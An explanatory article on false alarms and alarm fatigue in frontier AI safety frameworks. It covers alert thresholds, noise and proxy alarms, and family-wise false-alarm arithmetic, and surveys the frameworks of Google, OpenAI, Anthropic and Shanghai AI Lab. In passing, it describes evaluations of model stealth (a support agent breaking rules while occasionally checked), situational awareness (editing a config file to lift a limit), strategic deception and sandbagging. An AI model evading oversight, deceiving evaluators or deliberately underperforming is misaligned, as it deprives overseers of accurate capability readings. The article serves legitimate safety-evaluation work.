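# False alarms across many dangerous-capability indicators, and alarm fatigue

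## Capability indicators and the ways an alarm can be wrong

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it will test its most advanced models for and what it will do if it finds one. Typical examples are the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, automate serious cyberattacks, or do AI research at an expert's level. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, had published a framework by December 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish one that describes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

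Most frameworks are built around if-then commitments. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the general form, in which a developer promises to have risk mitigations Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay deployment or development if Y is not ready. Part of the appeal is that people who disagree about when dangerous capabilities will arrive, or whether they will, can support the same promise, because it requires safeguards only once a capability appears. Sceptics can therefore agree to it expecting to do little beyond testing. This works only if the tests are accurate. If a test wrongly indicates a dangerous capability, sceptics have to accept safeguards against something the model cannot do.

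### From a score to an obligation

An indicator is a test result or other measurement that a developer compares, under its framework, with a preset level for one dangerous capability. For example, a developer might give each new model twenty hacking challenges and use the number it solves as an indicator of cyber capability. Every member firm of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

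The developer fears a model that gives real help with a highly damaging attack. The capability threshold is the level at which the framework requires stronger safeguards (Google DeepMind calls it a Critical Capability Level). Suppose specialists expect a model at that level to solve about eighteen of the twenty challenges. The developer wants a warning before a model gets that far, so it sets the alert threshold, the score at which the indicator fires, at twelve. The gap between the two, here six challenges, is the safety buffer.

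Real frameworks are less precise than this arithmetic. Their capability thresholds usually describe harm in the world, and nobody can convert such a description into a number of solved challenges with much confidence. Developers therefore have to judge how wide the buffer should be. They want one partly because models improve between assessments. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, uses alert thresholds to flag that a model may reach the capability threshold before the next full assessment. Outsiders also get better at drawing ability out of a model after its release, so a launch-day score can understate what the same model will do some months later.

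When a score crosses the line, Google assesses how close the model is to the capability threshold, with outside experts where needed, and draws up a response plan. Most such plans consist of stronger safeguards, such as closer monitoring of users or tighter security to prevent theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey also contain conditions for halting a release, and eight contain conditions for halting development.

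Obligations can also begin before anyone has confirmed the capability. Some frameworks use a rule-out test, which presumes a capability is present until evidence shows otherwise. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model. It paused activities involving Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements, although the assessment was still preliminary, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Google had earlier been unable to rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Further analysis cleared the model, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*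 (2025). Such precautions take time, and OpenAI concedes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its safety requirements slow its releases.

### Noise, poor proxies and early warnings

The twenty-challenge test can fire in three quite different situations, and people tend to call all of them false alarms.

The simplest cause of a false alarm is noise. A model that averages eleven solved challenges over many runs might solve thirteen in one test and set off the alarm, even though its true ability is below the threshold. Language models vary in their answers to the same question, and scores also change with the wording of the prompt and the software that runs the test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes all three as problems for comparing models.

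A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. Google's testers gave Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessors between 10 and 200 attempts at each hacking challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty, and counted a challenge as solved if one attempt succeeded. This is reasonable because an attacker may need to succeed only once. But if a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a challenge on each independent attempt, testers would mark it solved about 10 percent of the time with 10 attempts and about 87 percent of the time with 200, even though the model's ability is the same. An alert threshold therefore means little unless the developer also fixes the number of attempts.

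A proxy alarm is harder to deal with, because the measurement itself is sound. A model can reliably solve nineteen of twenty challenges and still be unable to help with the attack the developer fears, because the challenges leave out something the attack requires.

Developers' tests can raise false alarms because most are easier than causing the harm, and developers have little choice about this. A conclusive test for biological weapons would require determined novices to try to produce and release one, using a model and basic equipment. Researchers can run milder versions with harmless substitutes, but these are slow and expensive, so most testing consists of questions and short exercises. A model that does badly on biology questions is unlikely to be able to stand in for an expert adviser in a laboratory, but doing well doesn't show that a model can. It may answer every question correctly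 and still fail to work out, from a beginner's muddled description, why an experiment went wrong. Or it may give the right diagnosis to a beginner who lacks the manual skill to use it. Google describes the information in its multiple-choice tests as necessary but not sufficient for helping someone cause harm, and it calls model evaluations in this field "highly uncertain proxies for actual harm".

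Cyber tests have the same weakness. Many are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that these cover only limited aspects of real attacks. A model can also pass without using the skill being tested, either because its training data included the solution to a similar task or because it finds a way around the problem. Gemini 3 Pro used an unintended shortcut on two of the eleven hard challenges it solved. Google's specialists read the transcripts, concluded that the model could probably have solved both the intended way too, and counted them as solved.

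Passing a test still removes one reason for thinking the model safe, and a pass is stronger evidence when the test includes more of the real task. A developer that dismisses every pass because the test was only a proxy will eventually have a model that passes every test the developer can set, and no result will be left that could oblige the developer to act. Failure on an easy test is reassuring only if the testers drew out the model's full ability and every route to the harm requires the skill they tested. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that fails at devising novel biological threats but contributes to a weapons effort in ways that nobody evaluated.

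An early warning is a correct alarm. The model reliably solves fourteen challenges, the challenges are a fair measure of the capability that matters, and the model's ability is within the safety buffer, above the alert threshold but below the capability threshold. The developer set the alert threshold to catch models in this range. Someone then has to find out how much of the buffer remains and get the safeguards ready while there is time.

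Even when such an alarm is not an error, it can feel like one to the people who follow it up. They drop other tasks, call in specialists, run more tests and perhaps hold back a launch, then report that the model has not reached the capability threshold, just as they would after a noise alarm or a proxy alarm. On Google's cyber indicator, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro all reached the alert threshold, and each time Google concluded that the model was below the capability threshold. The third alarm concerned a considerably more capable model, as Gemini 3 Pro solved eleven of the twelve hard challenges and the Gemini 2.5 models had solved six. Someone who read only the conclusions would miss that difference.

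Google treats the Gemini 3 Pro result as an early warning. It had expected the old challenges to become too easy and commissioned thirteen new ones, all simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed none of them from end to end. This is good evidence that the model was below the capability threshold, but weaker evidence about whether the alarm was an early warning, because the same pattern would appear if single-step exercises were a poor proxy for whole attacks. Only results from later models could distinguish these two readings, depending on whether those models start to complete whole attacks soon after mastering the steps.

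The right response to an alarm depends on its cause. Repeating the test will expose noise, but it can't distinguish a poor proxy from a model that is truly inside the buffer, because both will produce the same score again. A poor proxy calls for a more realistic test. If the warning is real, further testing can use up the time the buffer was meant to provide.

### Counting right and wrong alarms

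Strictly speaking, a false alarm occurs when an indicator fires but the model lacks the level of capability the indicator is set to detect. This includes noise alarms and proxy alarms, but not early warnings. Non-actionable alarms are a wider category that covers any alarm calling for no action, whether the measurement was wrong or correctly detected something harmless. Early warnings should not fall into this category, but in practice they will if nobody decided beforehand what people must do when a result crosses the alert threshold.

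Each reading of an indicator has four possible outcomes. The table's figures are invented and cover 200 readings, 10 of them on models that have the capability.

| | Capability present (10 readings) | Capability absent (190 readings) |
|---|---|---|
| **Indicator fires** | 9 true alarms | 19 false alarms |
| **Indicator stays silent** | 1 missed detection | 171 correct silences |

Sensitivity is the probability that the indicator fires when the capability is present, here nine in ten. In the tenth case, called a missed detection, the model has the capability but the indicator does not fire. The predictive value of an alarm is the share of alarms that are true, here 9 out of 28, or about a third. An indicator can therefore catch nine in ten dangerous models and still be wrong about two times out of three when it fires, because far more readings come from harmless models than from dangerous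 ones. Sensitivity matters most for judging whether a dangerous model could go undetected, while predictive value determines how often the people who respond to alarms find a real problem.

All of these figures depend on which capability level the columns refer to. On Google's reading, the Gemini 3 Pro alarm is true if the columns refer to the alert threshold and false if they refer to the capability threshold, even though the model and its score are the same in both cases. A false-alarm rate can't be interpreted unless the person quoting it says which of the two levels they mean.

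### Why the number of indicators matters

Developers accept some false alarms on purpose. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may send too many models for further assessment, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running an unnecessary test. This is sensible for a single indicator, but frameworks contain several indicators, and developers check them repeatedly. The Gemini 3 Pro report covers five domains, and Google provides for assessing various versions of a model before and after release.

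Each additional reading is another chance for a false alarm. The family-wise false-alarm probability is the probability that at least one indicator in the set gives a false alarm, and it can be high even when each indicator is fairly reliable. Because one alarm is enough to trigger an obligation, how often a developer interrupts work on a harmless model depends more on this probability than on the error rate of any single test.

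After many non-actionable alarms, responders may assume that the next one probably needs no action either. They may respond more slowly, more weakly or not at all, which is called alarm fatigue. They may also become more willing to override an alarm, which means deciding not to take the action it requires. If the same few people handle alarms in every domain, the effect may spread from one indicator to another. For example, a team that has learned to expect nothing from cyber alarms may also discount a biology alarm. Adding an indicator to catch one more danger could therefore make people less likely to act on the others.

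## Listing the indicators and the action each one requires

Google's testers set Gemini 3 Pro at least 45 scored tasks in hacking, AI research and evading oversight. They also gave it several sets of science questions, had specialists try to get dangerous advice from it, and ran a persuasion experiment with 610 people. But Google mentions alert thresholds in only four of the five areas it assessed. The family-wise false-alarm probability depends heavily on whether these tests contain four indicators or several dozen, so the first step is to list every indicator that can raise an alarm.

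An inventory needs one line for each measurement that can trigger an action by itself. Each line gives the risk domain, the capability level, the model version, the test, and who ran it. The test description includes how many attempts the model gets and which tools it can use. The line also gives who reads the result, what they must do if the indicator fires, and whether one firing is enough. Results that only inform someone's judgement belong in a separate list, since nobody is required to act on them.

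Suppose a developer has two tests for the same capability. If a positive result on either test triggers safeguards, one false positive is enough to cause a false alarm. If both tests must be positive, a false alarm requires two false positives, but one false negative is enough to miss a dangerous model.

### Google's seven capability levels

Google DeepMind lists version 3.1, from April 2026, as the latest edition of its framework. This version covers four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and AI research together with misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

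Within these domains Google defines seven capability levels. Five are Critical Capability Levels, which concern severe harm. The other two, new in this version, are Tracked Capability Levels, which concern significant but less than severe harm. Google sets alert thresholds only for the critical levels, but it uses the same kind of test to judge how close a model is to reaching the tracked levels.

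| Capability level in version 3.1 | Google's main tests of Gemini 3 Pro | Alert threshold | What reaching the level requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN help, severe harm | Three multiple-choice benchmarks, open-ended questions, red-teaming by experts | Yes | Safeguards, a safety case and internal approval before external release; security level 2+ |
| CBRN help, significant harm (tracked) | None at this level, which is newer than the tests | No | Safeguards and internal approval before external release |
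| Help with cyberattacks | 12 hard single-skill challenges, 13 multi-stage attacks | Yes | As for severe CBRN harm |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Automated dialogues, experiment with 610 people | Yes | As for severe CBRN harm |
| Acceleration of AI research | Five research-engineering tasks | Yes | Safeguards, a safety case and approval before external release or high-risk internal use; security level 3 |
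| Automation of AI research | The same five tasks | Yes | As for acceleration, with security level 4 |
| Stealth and situational awareness (tracked) | Four stealth tests, 11 situational-awareness tests | No | Safeguards and approval before external release or high-risk internal use; periodic risk assessments |

A safety case is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The security levels follow a scale that the research organisation RAND devised for protecting model weights. Google recommends these levels but allows itself to adjust them.

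Situational awareness is a model's ability to discover and use facts about the setting where it runs. In one test, a configuration file limits the model to very short outputs, and the model must notice the limit and edit the file to finish its task. Stealth is the ability to evade basic oversight. In one stealth test, the model plays a customer-support agent that can work faster by breaking rules, while a separate system occasionally checks on it.

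The table pairs tests from November 2025 with levels from April 2026, and the two don't match exactly. Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro against seven levels, including two for "instrumental reasoning" that no longer exist under that name. In version 3.1 of its framework, Google turned the lower one, almost word for word, into the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, dropped the higher one and added the tracked CBRN level. The total stayed at seven, but the contents and some of the obligations changed. Each line of an inventory therefore needs to state which version of the framework it comes from.

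Counting the tests also takes care. The older set of cyber challenges contains 50, but Google concentrated on the 12 hardest. The research-engineering benchmark has seven tasks, and Google left out two that need internet access. Google's report lists five stealth tests in one part and four in another, and gives results for four. Grouping the tasks into sets gives about a dozen: five for CBRN, two each for cyber, manipulation and misalignment, and one for AI research.

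Outside testers added six exercises covering all five areas. Google does not name the testers or describe any preset level that their results could cross. Its own specialists checked whether the outside findings agreed with the internal ones and took them into account. One outside team rated the model's potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as moderate, the second of four grades. Another found a substantial propensity for strategic deception in limited circumstances, but Google's specialists judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was poor at stealth and situational awareness. Both findings belong in the list of supporting evidence, because an outside test belongs in the inventory itself only if the developer has agreed in advance that a particular result would require it to act.

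### Where one result is enough and where experts decide

A single indicator can pass through several rules before anyone has to do anything. Google's practice of counting a cyber challenge as solved after one successful attempt is an any-one rule, applied to attempts. Solved challenges then add up to a score, which either reaches the alert threshold or doesn't. (Under version 3.1, alert thresholds may also draw on expert opinion, so this step need not be purely arithmetical.)

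Once a score reaches the alert threshold, cybersecurity specialists decide whether the model has reached the capability threshold. For CBRN, Google likewise describes a "holistic, expert-led decision". Because Google uses a rule-out test, it also applies safeguards when it remains unclear whether a model has reached the capability threshold.

At the top, reaching any one level is again enough to require action. Under version 3.1, a model passes without further conditions only if it has reached none of the seven levels. For example, a model at the cyber level needs cyber safeguards even if it is harmless in biology.

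An inventory of Google's indicators needs to list two triggers and the action each one requires. Crossing an alert threshold starts an assessment and a response plan, while a finding that the model has reached a capability level brings conditions on its release. A developer may be able to tolerate a fair number of false alerts, as long as the experts assessing the model catch them. But those experts can also mistakenly clear a model whose score correctly triggered an alert.

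The level for stealth and situational awareness requires both abilities together, so a model that hides its actions well but understands little about its surroundings would not reach it. Google relied on one benchmark for the two AI-research levels, reasoning that a model scoring far too low to automate research was also unable to speed it up substantially. Because both levels depend on the same benchmark result, treating them as two independent chances of a false alarm would overstate the risk.

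### How OpenAI, Anthropic and Shanghai AI Lab do it

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. Four of these six thresholds can be met in either of two ways, so ten separate conditions could put a model over a threshold. For example, a model reaches the Critical biological threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the engineering of a biological threat without human help.

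A High rating generally requires safeguards before release and tighter security during development. A Critical rating also requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified them. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it had placed Astra at the Critical cyber level after further evaluations, not because of one decisive score.

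OpenAI also monitors five less mature Research Categories. Some of these have consequences only in combination with another result. For instance, if a model has High or Critical capability in any Tracked Category, evidence that it can undermine safeguards raises the standard those safeguards must meet. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test, casts doubt on all the other readings. One of OpenAI's proposed responses is to replace the measured score with a cautious upper estimate of the model's capability, which would push several indicators towards their thresholds at once.

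OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers duties under the EU's AI Act and may define catastrophic risk differently. The same test result may therefore need two lines in the inventory, one for each set of duties. These counts may also soon be out of date, since OpenAI was preparing a new version of the *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

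Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has four thresholds, which cover help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. None has a fixed test. Anthropic gave up prespecified evaluations in 2024, partly because they might miss emerging risks and partly because they might raise false alarms by being "overly conservative relative to the actual threshold of concern". As a result, nobody can list Anthropic's indicators from the policy alone.

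The threshold for automated research comes closest to an explicit rule. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. A model also crosses it if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and in either case automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and they have to rely heavily on judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) conceded that ruling out an earlier version of the research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

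The action required when a model crosses a threshold also depends partly on other companies. Anthropic plans to put some safeguards in place whatever its competitors do, but it commits to delaying development only in certain situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. For an entry that could lead to a delay, the required-action field therefore has to include the state of the competition, which no test of the model can measure.

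*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) sets out the scheme with the most visible warning lines. It covers seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, deception and scheming, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between models. A model below the yellow line can go into routine use with monitoring. Crossing the yellow line requires stronger safeguards and controlled release, and crossing the red line requires a halt to development, deployment or both. The yellow line therefore requires more than Google's alert threshold, which leads first to an assessment.

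The laboratory ran 11 experiments on a pool of 18 models, which would give 198 readings if every model took every experiment. It assigned no zone to collusion, because it considers collusion a systemic risk that can't be determined from a model's capability alone. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, so a yellow result gives little help in deciding which of them needs attention first.

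### Every checkpoint adds readings

Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and test more than one of them. Google does a full assessment before the first external release of a new model. Later, when it finishes a round of post-training (the stage that refines a model after its initial training), it checks whether new versions have become materially more capable. These checks may include shortened dangerous-capability tests. If the increase is large enough, Google does another full assessment.

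Suppose a developer checks four indicators on each of five checkpoints before a release. That makes 20 readings per release, or 60 a year with three releases. If each of a dozen test sets could trigger an alarm separately, there would be 180 readings a year. The readings are not independent, since successive checkpoints of one model have much in common.

Testing several checkpoints adds chances for a false alarm only if a threshold crossing by any one of them counts. If the developer acts solely on the final version's score, the earlier scores can't cause a false alarm. Google's glossary allows "model" to mean a single checkpoint, which suggests that one checkpoint could be enough to start the process, but Google doesn't state the rule. A developer should settle this before testing begins, so that nobody has to decide whether an early alarm counts when they already know that a later checkpoint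 scored lower.

Google ran its full CBRN tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and only limited extra tests on the final one. The stealth and situational-awareness results and those of the outside testers also come from an earlier version. Google considered this acceptable because its general tests showed no material change in capability. The inventory should record when a result comes from an earlier version, because if capabilities changed undetected between versions, these indicators would not reflect the model people use.

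Test methods also change. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 100 attempts at each cyber challenge and Gemini 3 Pro had 75, but the newer model had more steps per attempt and new tools, including web search. Google acknowledges that these changes rule out a strict comparison. Applying an old alert threshold to a new method in effect creates a new indicator with its own false-alarm rate.

More frequent testing can also make each test worse. Anthropic once required a comprehensive assessment every three months, and found that teams were putting frequency ahead of thoroughness and better methods. In 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months. OpenAI's models pass through three stages (research, internal use and external release), with a safety review before each advance. OpenAI evaluates the safeguards at each stage as well as the model, so a full inventory would also list the safeguard tests that can keep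 a model from advancing.

### What the published documents leave out

Google doesn't publish its alert thresholds as numbers. On the cyber tests, readers can infer only that Gemini 3 Pro's score reached the threshold. For AI research, Google describes the score as "substantially below the alert threshold", so outsiders can't tell how wide the gap was. There may be good reasons to keep the exact levels private, such as the temptation to tune a model until it scores just under a public threshold, but they don't apply to an auditor who sees the figures in confidence.

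Google reports some run counts, including 75 attempts per cyber challenge and 24 runs on each research-engineering task. It says it tested "multiple" versions of Gemini 3 Pro but not how many, and it does not report how many attempts succeeded at each challenge. A model that succeeded once in 75 attempts could easily fail the same challenge on a retest, while one that succeeded 60 times almost certainly would not. Publishing the missing numbers would let outsiders estimate how much of the score was due to luck.

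Neither Google's report nor Anthropic's policy gives a false-alarm rate or a sensitivity for any indicator. Developers could estimate the error due to noise by repeating a test on the same model. Sensitivity is much harder to measure, because measuring it requires models known to have the dangerous capability.

Frameworks often leave unclear who makes the decision. Google's leaves approval to "the appropriate governance function", without naming a person or committee. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers on 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and every developer scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development,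 and it was often unclear who had the final say. The scores cover written commitments, which may differ from practice, and predate Google's and Anthropic's 2026 versions. Those versions still leave gaps of the kind the paper criticised, although Anthropic's does name its decision-makers.

An assessor who lacks these figures can enter "unknown" and use a range in the calculation. For Gemini 3 Pro, the low end is four readings from a single version of the model, one for each area with an alert threshold. The high end depends on how many versions Google's testers ran.

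## Computing the chance of at least one false alarm

To work out the chance of at least one false alarm across a set of indicators, a developer needs the number of indicators, *m*, and the probability *a* that a single indicator raises a false alarm. Each reading that can raise an alarm counts as one indicator.

On a harmless model, each indicator stays silent with probability 1 − a. Suppose the indicators err independently, so that a false alarm on one makes a false alarm on another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all of them stay silent is then 1 − a multiplied by itself m times. In every other case at least one fires, so the family-wise false-alarm probability is:

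1 − (1 − a)^m

Suppose a developer has 12 indicators, each for a different capability and each able to trigger action by itself. Every indicator has a false-alarm probability of 5 percent and a sensitivity of 90 percent, and the developer runs all 12 in four test rounds a year. These numbers are illustrative, since developers don't publish their error rates, but 12 is close to the number of test sets Google used on Gemini 3 Pro.

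If the model is harmless, the probability that none of the 12 indicators gives a false alarm is 0.95^12, or 54 percent. The chance of at least one false alarm in a round is therefore 46 percent, even though each indicator gives the correct result for a harmless model 19 times out of 20. Over a year the developer takes 48 readings, and the chance rises to about 91 percent.

| Readings | a = 1% | a = 5% | a = 10% |
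|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (the lowest count for Gemini 3 Pro) | 4% | 19% | 34% |
| 12 (one round of the example) | 11% | 46% | 72% |
| 48 (one year of the example) | 38% | 91% | 99% |

A developer can offset a larger number of readings by making each indicator harder to set off, at the price of more missed detections.

Drug regulators use the same arithmetic. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), covers trials that measure several outcomes and succeed if any one of them improves. If a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of seeming to work on each outcome, it has about a 7 percent chance of seeming to work on at least one of three independent outcomes, and about a 22 percent chance with ten. The FDA wants the overall chance kept to 2.5 percent, because a false positive can put a useless drug on the market. A false alarm about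 an AI model leads to unnecessary safeguards or a delay, so a developer may reasonably accept a much higher rate.

Formal work on AI testing doesn't always allow for false alarms. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model how well a set of tests tracks a system's most dangerous ability. They assume that a system fails any test above its true level, so the tests can miss a danger but can't raise a false alarm. They estimate the danger as the highest level that any test detects. This is reasonable under their assumption, but if tests can also raise false alarms, taking the highest result favours whichever test erred upwards.

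### Reusing the same tests through the year

The 91 percent figure depends on the four rounds being independent, so it is too high when a developer gives the same tests to closely related models. If the March model passes a hacking test that is a poor proxy for real attacks, the June model will probably pass it too. In the extreme case, every later round repeats the results of the first. The chance of at least one false alarm in the year then stays at 46 percent, but any false alarm in the first round recurs in the other three.

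Repeated checks of a clinical trial's results fall between these extremes, because each check includes the data from all earlier patients. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, considered trials of two equally effective treatments in which each check has a 5 percent chance of wrongly finding a difference. The chance of at least one such error is 13 percent after four checks and 19 percent after ten. If the checks were independent, it would be 19 percent after four and 40 percent after ten.

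If each of the 12 indicators behaved like Pocock's trials, it would have a 13 percent chance of at least one false alarm over four rounds, and the whole set would have about an 80 percent chance each year. Capability tests may overlap more or less than the data in a trial, so the 80 percent figure only illustrates the size of the effect. Even with overlap, a false finding becomes certain in Pocock's calculation if the organisers check often enough.

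### Why false alarms multiply as models improve

A harmless model's chance of setting off an indicator depends on how close the model is to the level the indicator is meant to detect. The calculation so far leaves this out and uses the same 5 percent chance for every harmless model.

Suppose an indicator is a test of 20 tasks that fires when a model passes at least 10, because the developer wants to detect models that can pass at least half of such tasks. A model with a true pass rate of 25 percent passes five on average and triggers the indicator about 1.4 percent of the time. A model with a true pass rate of 35 percent still lacks the capability, but triggers the indicator about 12 percent of the time. The table also gives the chance of at least one false alarm if a developer has 12 such indicators and the model has the same pass rate on all of them.

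| True pass rate | One indicator fires | At least one of 12 fires |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.4% | 15% |
| 30% | 4.8% | 45% |
| 35% | 12% | 79% |
| 40% | 24% | 97% |
| 45% | 41% | over 99% |

The running example's 5 percent therefore corresponds to a model that passes about 30 percent of the tasks. If a developer's models passed 25, 30, 35 and 40 percent of the tasks in four successive rounds, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year would exceed 99 percent, again assuming the rounds are independent. Reusing tests lowers the annual chance, but rapid progress can raise it above 91 percent.

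Sensitivity varies in the same way. A model that passes exactly half of such tasks has the capability, but the indicator misses it about 41 percent of the time. Sensitivity reaches 90 percent only once the true pass rate is a little above 60 percent. Anyone who quotes a test's error rate should therefore state which models it applies to.

These figures assume that a model has the same chance of passing each task, but real tasks differ in difficulty. A model that always solves the same seven tasks and never solves the other thirteen also has a pass rate of 35 percent, but it will score seven every time and never trigger the alarm. Repeating the test would suggest that false alarms are impossible, although the same model might have scored above the threshold on a different selection of 20 tasks. A developer that wants to know a therefore has to vary the tasks as well as repeat them.

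The false-alarm probability of a rule-out test also depends heavily on the number of attempts. Suppose a developer must show, with 95 percent confidence, that a model succeeds at a dangerous task less than 10 percent of the time. Twenty failures in 20 attempts would not be enough, because a model with a 10 percent success rate would also fail all 20 about 12 percent of the time. No result from 20 attempts could meet the standard, so the indicator always fires and its false-alarm probability is 100 percent. With 30 attempts, the developer can rule the capability out only if every attempt fails. A model that succeeds 2 percent of the time would have at least one success, and so cause a false alarm, in about 45 percent of such tests.

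Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, give methods for calculating how many attempts are needed to support a claim that a capability is absent, including when a developer tests several capabilities at once. They applied the methods to published evaluations and found that several well-known reports of absent capabilities rested on too little testing. Such reports can hide real dangers. But if the developers had applied a strict rule-out test to the same data, they would probably have got a large number of alarms, many of them only because there were too few attempts.

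### Alarms that arrive together

The 46 percent figure for a single round also assumes that the 12 indicators err independently. If their false alarms always occurred together, the chance would be 5 percent, the same as for one indicator. If no two false alarms ever coincided, the chances would add up to 12 × 5 = 60 percent. This sum, m × a, is the highest the chance can be under any pattern of dependence.

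| How false alarms occur | Chance of at least one in a round | Average number when there is at least one |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 together | 5% | 12 |
| Independently | 46% | 1.3 |
| Never two together | 60% | 1 |

The developer gets an average of 0.6 false alarms per round in all three cases. Dependence between the indicators changes only how those alarms are distributed across rounds, which can range from rare rounds in which every indicator fires to frequent rounds with a single alarm.

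Real indicators probably fall between firing together and firing independently, because they measure many of the same abilities. Google notes that its risk assessments necessarily involve cross-cutting capabilities, such as reasoning, tool use and scientific understanding. A model that improves at these is likely to score higher on hacking challenges, biology questions and research tasks at once, whether or not it can cause the harm each test is meant to indicate.

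Ordinary benchmarks show how strong this common element can be. In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) compared the scores of 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks covering academic knowledge, coding, instruction following and paid professional work. A configuration is a model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and a single underlying dimension accounted for 79 percent of the variation in scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90 percent for 19 models on five older benchmarks.

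Twelve indicators are not equivalent to one. Zhu also found that several dimensions predicted a model's score on a benchmark left out of the analysis better than one did, at least with the statistical methods that fitted best. None of these benchmarks was designed to test for dangerous capabilities. Even when scores on two tests are correlated across many models, a lucky result for one model on a hacking test gives no reason to expect a lucky result on a biology test. The errors most likely to coincide are proxy alarms and any caused by a change to shared testing software.

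There is also some evidence that dangerous capabilities can emerge together. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, uses perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), as an indicator of general ability. He wrote that powerful capabilities in both cybersecurity and mathematics emerged as OpenAI's models passed a certain level of perplexity, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). This is one company's account of two fields, and it concerns real capabilities, not false alarms. But if real capabilities arrive together, models will also tend to approach several thresholds together, which is when false alarms are most common.

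Suppose that in nine rounds out of ten the developer tests a model far below every threshold, and each indicator has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm. In the tenth it tests a much stronger model that is just short of every threshold, and each indicator's chance is 41 percent. The average is still 5 percent. But the chance of at least one false alarm is 11 percent in an ordinary round and nearly 100 percent in the round with the strong model, where there are about five false alarms on average. Averaged over all rounds, the chance of at least one is 20 percent, less than half the 46 percent that the basic formula gives.

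Such a developer could conclude from nine fairly quiet rounds that its indicators almost never err. In the tenth round, several alarms would then go off at once, on the model that most needs careful assessment. The developer might take the number of alarms as strong confirmation, even though one general improvement caused many of them, or it might decide that the test software was broken. It can reduce the risk of either mistake by estimating the false-alarm probability separately for models at different distances from the threshold, because the average over all models is too high for the ordinary rounds and too low for the tenth.

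### How many alarms are true

So far, every model has been harmless. To find the predictive value of an alarm, the developer also needs the prior chance, the probability before anyone sees the test result that the model has the capability. The running example uses 2 percent for each capability.

In 1,000 readings, 20 would then come from models with the capability, and the indicator would fire on 18 of them. The other 980 would come from models without it, and the indicator would fire on 49 of them. So 18 of the 67 alarms, or about 27 percent, would be true.

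The same calculation is quicker with odds. The prior odds that the capability is present are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. An alarm is 18 times as likely when the capability is present as when it is absent (90 percent divided by 5 percent). This factor, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly an alarm counts as evidence for the capability. Multiplying the prior odds by 18 gives odds of 18 to 49, which is again a probability of 27 percent.

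Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses likelihood ratios to show why a high success rate is not enough to identify an unsafe model. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. If a procedure succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 90 percent of safe ones, its result gives no information about whether the model is unsafe. The same is true of a capability indicator whose false-alarm probability is as high as its sensitivity.

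The predictive value changes a great deal with the prior chance and the false-alarm probability. The table keeps sensitivity at 90 percent.

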